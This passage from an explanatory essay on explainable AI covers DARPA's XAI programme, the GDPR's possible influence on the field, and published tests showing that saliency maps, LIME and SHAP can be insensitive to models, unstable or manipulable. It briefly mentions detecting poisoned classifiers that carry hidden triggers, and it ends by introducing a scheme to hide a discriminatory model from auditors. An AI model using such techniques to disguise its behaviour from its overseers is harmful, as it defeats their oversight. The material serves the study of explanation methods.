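| 2020 | $26.1 million | Request |

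The first three years add up to $47.4 million, and the request would bring the total to $73.4 million. DARPA had asked for $22 million for 2019 but later reported $18.8 million, so this request may also be higher than the final figure. The programme continued into 2021, which the table does not cover. In 2018 the programme took up about a quarter of DARPA's $69.2 million budget line for artificial intelligence and human-machine symbiosis.

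European funders also supported explainability research, through a European Research Council grant called XAI, a 2019 call for proposals from the funding network CHIST-ERA and a training network called NL4XAI. If the GDPR influenced public funding anywhere, it probably did so in Europe. DARPA's papers show why one large funder paid, but others may have paid because of the law.

### What the programme found out about users

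DARPA wanted its teams to test explanations on people. For the first 18 months, each team would choose its own test problems, and for the remaining 30, a government evaluator would set the same problems for every team. In the planned tests, a person would do a task with help from the system, which would explain its decisions along the way. The evaluator would measure how accurate the model was and how much its explanations helped the person understand and manage it, and would compare the results with those of existing techniques that had only a basic interface.

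By July 2021, when the programme was ending, 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, according to Turek's slides from that month, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. About 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. Turek found that explanations could improve users' work only if the task was hard enough. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Trust rose significantly further when users could also give the system advice, as in a study of self-driving cars that accepted written rules from people.

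These conclusions come from the agency that paid for the work, and the slides include neither effect sizes nor the number of studies that found a benefit. Still, the conditions make the findings more credible, because an agency that only wanted to advertise its programme would probably not admit that explanations can get in the way. For a lender, the most useful lesson is that a customer's approval of an explanation is poor evidence that it has helped her.

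In one of Turek's examples, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a model that detects a collapsed lung on medical images. For each new image, their method picked the training examples that would best teach a radiologist why the model had decided as it did. The radiologists then predicted the model's answers better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. This was a narrow success, because it shows that they learned about the model but does not show that they made better diagnoses.

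Other results did not depend on a person understanding anything. The guided zoom technique compares the evidence behind a classification with evidence from the network's training, and uses the comparison to correct the network's first answer. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. In another project, a person with an explanation tool did better than the automated systems of September 2020 at finding "poisoned" classifiers, which are models trained to give wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger appears. Using explanations to find faults in this way requires neither a person affected by a decision nor a legal right.

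### More papers, but few tests on people

The number of papers on explainable AI grew exponentially at 12 leading AI and machine learning conferences, according to a count by Nauta and colleagues (2023). Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) reproduce the count in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and describe the topic's move from niche to prominent at all the major conferences within a decade. The field got its own conference in 2023.

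The number of papers on explanations cannot show why people wrote them. It also cannot show that interest in explanations grew faster than interest in machine learning generally. That would require the share of machine learning papers that deal with explanations.

How researchers tested their methods is slightly better evidence of whom the methods were for. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes a survey of how many papers check their explanations on real people. Earlier surveys were small, and two covered only around 25 papers. One would expect researchers who developed these methods mainly for people with a right to understand a decision to test them on such people. They often didn't, which suggests that many had another audience in mind, perhaps other developers. This is weak evidence, though, because a study with human participants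 takes more time and money than a test on a standard dataset.

### The case for the law

Researchers cited the right to explanation as a reason for their work. For example, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a 2021 conference paper, states that European Union regulation "requires right to explanation" for any algorithm whose decisions significantly affect users. Lawyers had been disputing that claim for four years by then. The sentence also omits the condition that the decision be solely automated, which makes the right sound much broader than anything in Article 22.

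A sentence like this shows what researchers thought would justify a paper, which may not be why they wrote it. In an introduction, researchers have to persuade reviewers that their problem matters, and citing a new law with heavy fines is an efficient way to do that. Someone who had been working on saliency maps since 2014 could add the sentence in 2017 without changing anything else.

The counterfactual method is much stronger evidence of the law's influence, because Wachter and colleagues designed it to serve the GDPR's aims. Computer scientists were already using nearly the same search to fool neural networks, so even without the GDPR somebody might have turned it into a way of advising loan applicants, but the law seems at least to have hastened this.

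Chung and colleagues complain that new and coming laws had also prompted companies to market "half-baked" products for explanation and risk management. They expected companies facing legal uncertainty to spend heavily on explainable models, even where these made the systems neither more accurate nor safer. This description of the market is plausible, but they give no figures, and they are writing about several laws at once, including the EU's AI Act and a proposed directive on liability for AI.

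Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that machine learning researchers developed explainability before lawyers and regulators took an interest, because they needed to understand opaque systems to repair and improve them. The term goes back to the 1980s and 1990s. In their account, regulators later "enlisted" the existing field to secure the right they wanted. They suggest that the field then turned towards end users as AI systems spread into areas that the law already regulated.

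### What came before the regulation

The dates of the methods support Wasserman Rozen and colleagues. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and LIME are all older than the GDPR, and their developers were reacting to models that performed well but that nobody could interpret. DARPA gave the same reason for its programme. This reason also explains why so much of the early work concerned photographs, which the GDPR cannot explain. Article 22 covers decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and university places, not the labelling of photographs. A lender, for example, makes such decisions from a file of features.

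The United States required reasons for some individual decisions before Europe did. Under the rules of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law of 1974, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons. Chung and colleagues quote the requirement that the statement "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. The lender may not merely refer to its internal standards or policies, or merely tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

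If the invented lender were American, it could therefore not have written to the applicant, "You scored 7 and we require 20." It would have had to name a reason such as her short time in the job or her missed payment. This requirement is more definite than anything in the GDPR's articles, and it also applies when a human makes the decision. In 2024 Chung and colleagues considered it the only binding rule on explainability in US law. They read it as barring lenders from using any black box if they cannot isolate the main factors behind a refusal.

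The American rule complicates the causal question because it shows that a legal demand for reasons need not set off a wave of research. As long as lenders used scorecards, they could read the reasons from the points on the card. A lender needs a method like SHAP only when it replaces the scorecard with a model that has no such points. The need for these methods therefore depends on both the existing legal demand and the newer, opaque models.

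But the rule also means that some of the legal demand for explanations could have come from outside Europe. An American bank that wanted to use a neural network for credit decisions in 2018 needed a list of principal reasons for every refusal under a law more than forty years old, and would have needed it without the GDPR. A researcher who worked on that problem was responding to the American law.

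### Why researchers explained one prediction at a time

The law may have influenced the direction of the research more than its existence. Chung and colleagues read Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires notice when the controller collects the data, as calling for a global explanation. They think Articles 15 and 22 probably call for a local explanation after the decision, when the person asks for one, and that the American credit rule does too.

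Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that courts and public agencies constantly give reasons for particular decisions, so regulators who wanted to control machines naturally turned to the same practice. They find that having to give reasons serves four purposes: it leads to better and fairer decisions, helps people challenge a decision, respects them as responsible agents, and strengthens the authority of whoever decides.

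In their view, an explanation of a machine's output serves only the last of these well. Having to write down reasons may make an official think harder or change her mind, but running SHAP on a network afterwards doesn't change the score it computed. The argument is a little too sweeping, because the second purpose does not depend on the decider's state of mind. An applicant who learns that a stranger's missed payment counted against her can have the record corrected, whatever produced the decision. But the argument is right that regulators lost the effect of giving reasons on the decider's thinking when they extended the practice from officials to models.

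The right to an explanation may have led researchers to work on explaining single predictions. A company that has to explain a decision to each person separately would look for software that explains one case at a time. Researchers who want others to use their work might then build that software and cite the right in their introductions. Each step is plausible, but the chain is an inference. Neither Chung and colleagues nor Wasserman Rozen and colleagues show researchers choosing local methods because of a legal duty.

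There are also good technical reasons for explaining single predictions. LIME relies on the fact that a simple model can often imitate a complicated one around a single input, even when it could not do so everywhere. An image network classifies one photograph at a time, so it is natural to ask about one photograph. DARPA, which did not have to explain decisions to refused applicants, also began with individual decisions. In its call for proposals, it described explaining a model's individual decisions as the "most basic capability" of an explanation system. It ranked explaining the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model as more advanced, and letting the user find and correct the model's mistakes as the most sophisticated.

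So the law can hardly have been the reason researchers started with single predictions. If it had an effect, it was probably to keep them working on single predictions. A company that owes each applicant an answer has, at best, met its duty once it can explain individual decisions. It gains nothing under Article 15 by going on to DARPA's more advanced capabilities, although those are the ones that would reveal the invented lender's database error. That error gave 198 points to everyone whose length of employment was unknown.

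### How one could tell the causes apart

Deep learning began to spread rapidly in 2012, DARPA planned its programme in 2015, the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and funding began in 2017. These possible causes are so close together that a rise in publications is consistent with all of them. Several comparisons would better separate their effects.

The simplest test would be to measure explainability papers as a share of all machine learning papers, and see whether that share rose faster after the spring of 2016 or of 2018 than before. If the GDPR had a large effect, the share should also have risen more among researchers in Europe than among those elsewhere. This comparison is imperfect, since the regulation also applies to foreign companies with customers in Europe, and researchers outside Europe can read Goodman and Flaxman too.

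The subject matter of the papers would help separate the effect of the law from that of deep learning's success. If the law drove the research, growth should appear in methods for records about people, in areas such as credit and hiring, whereas deep learning would lead to growth in methods for images and text. To test whether the law kept researchers working on single predictions, one could compare the proportion of local methods, which explain single predictions, in papers that cite the GDPR and papers that do not, and check whether researchers who began citing it also changed what they worked on.

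Funding records would be more direct. Papers usually acknowledge their funders, so one could count how many were funded by DARPA, European programmes or companies. Calls for proposals and grant applications would show the reasons funders and researchers gave before the work began, which is better evidence than an introduction written afterwards. A European call that named the GDPR as its purpose, followed by papers from teams new to the subject, would come about as close as possible to proving that the law caused their research.

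Chung and colleagues and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues offer histories and arguments, not tests of this kind. Much of the raw material for one is available. Nauta and colleagues put their selection of papers online, and a researcher could begin by reading the introductions to those papers.

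## Tests of whether saliency maps reflect the model, 2017 to 2026

Testing a saliency map is difficult because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Sundararajan and colleagues had therefore relied on axioms instead of experiments.

From 2017 researchers worked around this by changing something whose effect they knew in advance, such as the network's weights, and checking whether the map responded as it should. Their tests cover three different failures:

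- **Insensitive to the model.** The map stays much the same when someone replaces the network with a different one.
- **Unstable.** The map changes a lot although the prediction is the same and the image looks the same.
- **Wrong location.** The map highlights pixels that the network does not rely on.

A method can have one of these faults without the others. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture, is very stable, but its output does not depend on any network.

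### A shift that changes the map and nothing else

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same amount to every input and adjust the network so that its outputs stay identical. With one feature, the model is f(x) = wx + b. If every input rises by m, subtracting wm from the constant cancels the shift:

w(x + m) + (b − wm) = wx + b

The two models make the same prediction for everyone, and the gradient is w in both. But gradient × input, an attribution method that multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, gives wx for the first model and w(x + m) for the second.

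The invented lender could do this by accident. Suppose it starts recording income as the difference from the average, still in thousands of euros. The average is 40, so m is −40 and the formula gains a constant of 20. The refused applicant's income is now recorded as −10 instead of 30, and together with the constant it still adds 0.5 × (−10) + 20 = 15 points to her score. But gradient × input now attributes −5 to her income instead of 15. If the lender recorded incomes relative to €30,000, her income would get an attribution of zero.

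Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on two versions of a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient × input did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was an image of zeros, because zero means black in the first version and white in the second.

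Kindermans and colleagues then calculated a shift that, when added to every image, made gradient × input show a hand-drawn cat. They kept the shift small enough to leave the digit visible. Integrated gradients also showed the cat, with either baseline. A viewer would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but the researchers doubt that anyone would catch the same manipulation in a model for sound or text.

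This objection to integrated gradients is weaker than it looks, because the method compares an input with a baseline. A user who adds a cat to every image should add it to the baseline too, and the cat then cancels out. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods would have passed if the data had been normalised first, though not for every possible transformation. The test does show that these attributions depend on how somebody chose to encode the data, which the person reading the explanation usually does not know.

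### Small changes to the image

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) keeps the network the same and changes the image slightly. The researchers took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference image.

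Random changes of this size disturbed all three. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The maps kept their general shape, however, so a person looking at them might not have noticed much.

Deliberate changes to the image altered the maps more. The researchers adjusted the image in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most, and kept the most altered map that left the predicted class unchanged. In one example, the network still classified a photograph as a trailer truck, but all three maps highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

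Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect by the large number of inputs. Take a model with a single non-linear function g applied to a weighted sum, S = g(w · x). If one changes the input by a small amount δ, the importance score of every feature changes by roughly the proportion

(w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

where g′ and g″ are the first and second derivatives of g. Moving each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes w · δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and the vector w has length 1, that sum is √n. It is 10 for 100 inputs and about 388 for the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. In this simplest model, all the scores change by the same factor and their ranking survives. A network with many units can change different scores by different factors, which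 reorders them.

They also defend the methods they attacked. A gradient map is meant to measure sensitivity at one exact input, and it does so correctly both before and after the input is changed. In their view, the fragility is in the network. For example, with the lender who ignores income above €50,000, the gradient is 1 at an income of €49,500 and 0 at €50,500, and both values are correct. Integrated gradients, with zero income as the baseline, gives average gradients of 1 and 0.99. This small difference suggests why the method was harder to disturb.

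*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) partly supports this defence. Networks that resist small changes to their inputs tend to have more interpretable gradient maps. But the paper measures interpretability by how well the map lines up with the image, and a map can line up with the image without reflecting the network.

The defence is mathematically correct but offers users little reassurance. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical but their maps highlight different places, it matters little to her whether the method or the network caused the difference.

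### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. The paper lists debugging, detecting bias and regulation (citing Goodman and Flaxman) as possible uses for explanations. All three require a map that depends on what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) describes two tests. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for a large ImageNet network, and the map after each step was compared with the original. The second test trained a network to memorise images whose labels had been shuffled. The network reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but could only guess on new ones. A map that explained the relationship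 between images and labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still covers the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Picture remains, signs scrambled | Picture remains, signs change |

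Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to restore fine detail, also failed. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map, which passes, by the guided backpropagation map, which fails.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients maps fell to zero almost immediately, but it stayed high if they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class. It stayed high because integrated gradients and similar methods multiply something like a gradient by the input. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the weights are. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, only the digit can be highlighted, even if the network is random. An analyst could easily mistake the map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

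Others obtained similar results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that, unlike guided backpropagation, leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

### Why guided backpropagation reproduces the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained, in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough pattern detectors.

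A made-up example with a patch of two pixels shows the mechanism. The first pixel is bright and the second dark, so the patch is (1, 0). The network has two copies of each of four detectors, whose weights are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). One copy of each detector counts for the class, with an output weight of +1, and the other counts against it, with −1.

Only detectors with a positive input stay active on the way forward, which leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), the ones that partly resemble the patch. The ordinary gradient adds the copies that count for the class and subtracts those that count against it:

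(1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so nothing cancels:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

This is the original patch, twice as bright. Another class would have different output weights, but if they are random, about half would still be positive, so the result would be much the same. In a real random network, the ordinary gradient doesn't cancel completely, so the gradient map looks like noise, as it should for a network that has learned nothing.

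Nie and colleagues call the image recovery *partial* because a trained network's weights are not random and its early layers filter out patches without edges. They tested this by altering a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

The explanation stayed the same after an invisible change to the image, when it should have changed along with the network's answer. The previous test would count this stability as a strength, but stability is only good in a map that also responds to the model.

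### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. The two maps can therefore be alike even if the method is sensitive to the model. The same problem may arise with ImageNet, where many photographs have one object in the middle.

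They designed tasks in which the correct map could not look like a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both were 99% accurate. In another, they divided objects into two groups, put a photograph from each group side by side, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Given an espresso and a baboon, for example, it had to name the espresso. In the examples they show, both the gradient map and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer, while the maps for a random network covered both objects.

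This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. It doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, who kept the network the same and changed the class. Guided backpropagation might show which parts of a picture a network responds to, but not which parts count towards one class rather than another. For a refused loan applicant, that would be like getting a list of the fields the lender reads without being told which ones led to the refusal.

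Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they conclude that a carefully designed test of this dependence is so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have two further objections. The first concerns noise. One common measure of how similar two maps are, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

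(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and output random noise would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their high scores.

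Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake or grass, the upper layers can't respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after the randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

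They also report that when they gradually replaced the highest-ranked regions of an image with blurred copies, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the network's output much better than gradient maps, gradient × input or integrated gradients did. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one in the randomisation test.

The objection about noise casts more doubt on passes than on failures. The objection about lower layers can be a reason to discount a failure when only the upper layers are random, but Adebayo and colleagues continued until every layer was random, and guided backpropagation still barely changed. The blurring result is harder to dismiss, but an edge detector might also do well on that test, since blurring an object's edges makes the object harder to recognise. The main comparison does not include an edge detector.

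### Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) included an edge detector in its test of whether saliency maps highlight the right pixels. The obvious test is to delete the highest-ranked pixels and measure how far the network's accuracy falls, but accuracy may fall merely because the network has never seen a damaged picture. On ImageNet, deleting 90% of the pixels at random reduced accuracy from 76.68% to about 0.5%.

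They therefore deleted the pixels from the training images as well and trained a new network from scratch, a procedure they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). With 90% of the pixels gone at random, the new network still achieved 63.53%. A good map should do more damage than random deletion, because it removes the pixels that carry the information. The researchers produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. These are the averages for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

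| How they chose the pixels to remove | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

The three standard methods did worse than random deletion, with a few exceptions when the researchers removed fewer pixels. For instance, with 10% of the pixels removed from a set of bird photographs, guided backpropagation left an accuracy of 58.47%, compared with 60.11% for random deletion. But overall, Hooker and colleagues judged all three methods "worse or on par" with chance.

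The two successful methods add random noise to 15 copies of the image and calculate a gradient map for each. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps without squaring them, did no better than chance, although people often prefer its cleaner pictures.

Part of the problem was that the researchers ranked pixels from the most positive to the most negative, so a pixel that counted strongly against a class came last. Squaring the values before ranking them made the standard methods slightly better than random. Integrated gradients thus does better in the randomisation test when researchers keep the signs, and better in this test when they drop them, so its reputation depends partly on how each research team processed its maps.

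Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining also has a drawback, because the new network is not the one whose predictions the map explained. Suppose the invented lender's records also contained the tax each applicant had paid, which the formula did not use. A faithful explanation would rank income highly. But a new model trained without income could use tax instead and lose little accuracy, so the correct explanation would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues reply that measuring accuracy at several levels of deletion would reveal this, because accuracy would drop sharply once the last redundant feature was deleted.

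Neighbouring pixels are similarly redundant. When scattered pixels are deleted, a new network can infer them from their neighbours, but deleting a solid block removes the neighbours too. This favours smooth maps like those of Grad-CAM, a method Hooker and colleagues did not test. Two later papers tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods, and integrated gradients did poorly despite the axioms it satisfies. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM again did well, but deleting pixels chosen using integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

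The 2021 paper suggests that smoothness was helping Grad-CAM. Blurring the maps from the paper's own method made its results similar to Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test. Some of Grad-CAM's success, and possibly some of VarGrad's, may therefore come from deleting pixels in clumps.

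### When a person marks the right place

Radiologists can outline the abnormality in a medical scan, and researchers can then measure how much of the saliency map falls inside the outline. This takes much less computation than retraining hundreds of networks, and it is close to what a doctor wants to know. But it tests the network and the map together, so a low score doesn't show that the map is wrong. The network may be relying on something outside the outline.

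LIME would fail a comparison with human markings on the classifier that took snow for a sign of wolves, because a person would outline the animal and LIME correctly highlighted the snow. Conversely, an edge detector could score well on photographs with one large object against a plain background. A hospital can use such a comparison to check whether a particular system points to the right place, but can't use it to separate a fault in the explanation from a fault in the model unless someone knows what the model relies on. Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks provide that knowledge, but they are much simpler than interpreting a scan.

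### The methods in 2025 and 2026

The results for the four main methods follow. A dash means the studies described here did not test the method in that way.

| Method | Recoding the inputs | Random weights | Small image changes | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Passes | Passes, perhaps helped by noise | Unstable | No better than chance |
| Guided backpropagation | Passes | Fails on standard images, passes on special tasks | — | No better than chance |
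| Grad-CAM | — | Passes | — | Good, perhaps helped by blur |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the baseline | Passes only if one keeps the signs | Unstable, but less so | No better than chance |

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but they disagree about what a result means. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image network with built-in explanations. Randomising the weights changed the maps, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result does not justify that conclusion, because maps of pure noise would also have changed.

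*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite result for SplitLRP, one of its own new methods. After the researchers randomised the last three layers of a network, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was still about 1.00. In 2018 this would have been a reason to discard the method, but the researchers cite the known shortcomings of such tests and treat this one as a complementary diagnostic. This is reasonable, because they randomised only the last layers, which is the case that Binder and colleagues' second objection covers. Still, a correlation of 1.00 is very high after randomising the final layers, and randomising the remaining layers would show whether the objection explains it.

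*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. Calling them necessary is fair if they randomise the whole network and use images for which a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps.

Grad-CAM has the best record of the four, but a lender can't use it, because it needs a convolutional layer and a credit file isn't an image. Integrated gradients does work on a credit file, but the lender would have to choose a baseline, and the applicant would have no image to compare with the result.

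## How LIME and SHAP can mislead, 2018 to 2026

Before a lender can use LIME or SHAP on a credit file, somebody has to make several choices that the applicant usually doesn't see. With SHAP, one choice is whom to compare her with.

The refused applicant earns €30,000, has been in her job for a year, has missed one payment and scores 7. Compared with the average applicant, her short time in the job counted most against her. The lender could instead compare her only with the applicants it approved, who average an income of €54,000, five years in the job and no missed payments. It could also compare her with applicants in the first year of a job, who average €32,000, one year and 0.2 missed payments.

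| Comparison group | Average score | Income | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 25 | −5 | −8 | −5 |
| Approved applicants | 37 | −12 | −8 | −10 |
| Applicants in the first year of a job | 16 | −1 | 0 | −8 |

The applicant and the formula are the same in every row, but a different feature comes first each time. The lender could therefore give her low income, her short time in the job or her missed payment as the main reason, and the contributions would add up correctly in each case.

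It is hard to say which group is right. Someone who asks why she was refused probably wants to know how she differs from the people who were approved, which favours the second row. But that row explains a gap of 30 points, and she was only 13 short. The third row would be more useful if she suspected the lender of treating her worse than others who have just started a job.

### Credit for features the model ignores

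SHAP comes in two versions that treat unknown features differently. The conditional version averages over people who resemble the applicant in the known features. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the comparison group, whether or not those values fit the known ones. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), people mainly use the interventional version in practice.

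Suppose again that the lender's file records the tax each applicant paid, which the formula ignores, and that income can be worked out from the tax. In the conditional version, with all applicants as the comparison group, learning either her tax or her income first lowers the expected score by 5, and then learning the other doesn't change it. Averaging over both orders gives each feature −2.5, so half the reduction is attributed to tax, even though the formula doesn't use it.

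The interventional version correctly gives −5 for income and 0 for tax. But to calculate these values, it has to score imaginary people who earn the average income and pay only her much lower tax. This does no harm with a simple formula, but a neural network trained without examples of such people might give them almost any score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions several earlier counterexamples of this sort. In 2020, for instance, Kumar and colleagues described simple cases in which even exact SHAP values contradict human intuition. The Shapley rule divides a total fairly, given its axioms, but the axioms don't establish that a fair share of the total is what people mean by a feature's importance.

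One number per feature also hides how features work together. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, a fever alone or a cough alone gives 5, and both together give 2. For a patient with both, SHAP assigns +1 to each symptom. An extended version with a separate term for each pair of features would assign +5 to each symptom and −8 to having both, which describes the rule completely. The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg presented the general result in a conference talk, as reported by Jessica, a statistics blogger. The extended values recover the model as a sum of separate terms only if they include interactions among as many features as the largest interaction in the model. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and a neural network may combine many more than two features at a time, so a complete explanation would be unreadable.

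An attribution can mislead even when it describes the model's calculation correctly. Suppose a lender's income field includes one-off bonuses, which are unrelated to repayment, and another field records the bonuses separately. A good model would subtract them from income. SHAP would then show a large bonus counting against an applicant, who might conclude that the lender distrusts people who receive bonuses. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give them importance. I would not call these attributions unfaithful, since the model does use the bonus, but they are easy to misread as facts about who repays.

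### Different answers to the same question

LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations. Suppose one run on the sickness score draws a patient with both symptoms, one with only a cough and one with neither, whose scores are 2, 5 and 0. The only linear model that fits these three gives the cough +5 and the fever −3. If another run draws a patient with only a fever instead of the one with only a cough, the fever gets +5 and the cough −3.

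A real run uses far more than three copies, so with two symptoms it would soon cover all four combinations. But 30 on-or-off features have more than a billion combinations, and any sample covers a tiny fraction of them. How much this matters depends on the model. For the invented lender's linear formula, any sample with enough variety gives the same weights.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that LIME's results depend on the number of copies as well as the width σ. They acknowledge that researchers have since found principled ways to choose the width and to measure an explanation's uncertainty. A lender could also fix the random numbers so that every run gives the same explanation, but this would not make the explanation more accurate, and the lender could try several sets before fixing one.

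Different methods also disagree with each other. Bordt and colleagues used four of them to explain one person's prediction from a 12-feature model trained on a standard income dataset. SHAP gave a large contribution to the first feature, while a method derived from counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. These methods arguably measure different things, which Bordt and colleagues see as the problem, because the person affected receives only one of the explanations.

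Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022 and found that practitioners often resolve it with ad hoc rules of thumb. Practitioners seem to have few alternatives. A sanity check can rule out a method that ignores the model, but Bordt and colleagues argue that no test can establish which of two reasonable methods is "more correct", because there is no true explanation to compare them with.

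Explanations can also differ between models that make the same decisions. In one example from Bordt and colleagues, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions on a diabetes dataset, but SHAP gave different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. In another, SHAP's explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels. Some saliency maps failed in a similar way with shuffled labels, though this example is an illustration and not a systematic test.

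*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, two lending models may be equally accurate even though one relies on income and the other on tax. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and tax first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about one of the models or incomplete, because it leaves the two features unranked. This trade-off matters to a refused applicant mainly if the lender has retrained the model by the time she asks, because she wants to know about the model that refused her.

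### A discriminatory model that looks harmless

The failures described so far were unintentional. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let customers and regulators examine it with these methods. These examiners can submit any input they like, but they can't see the model's inner workings.

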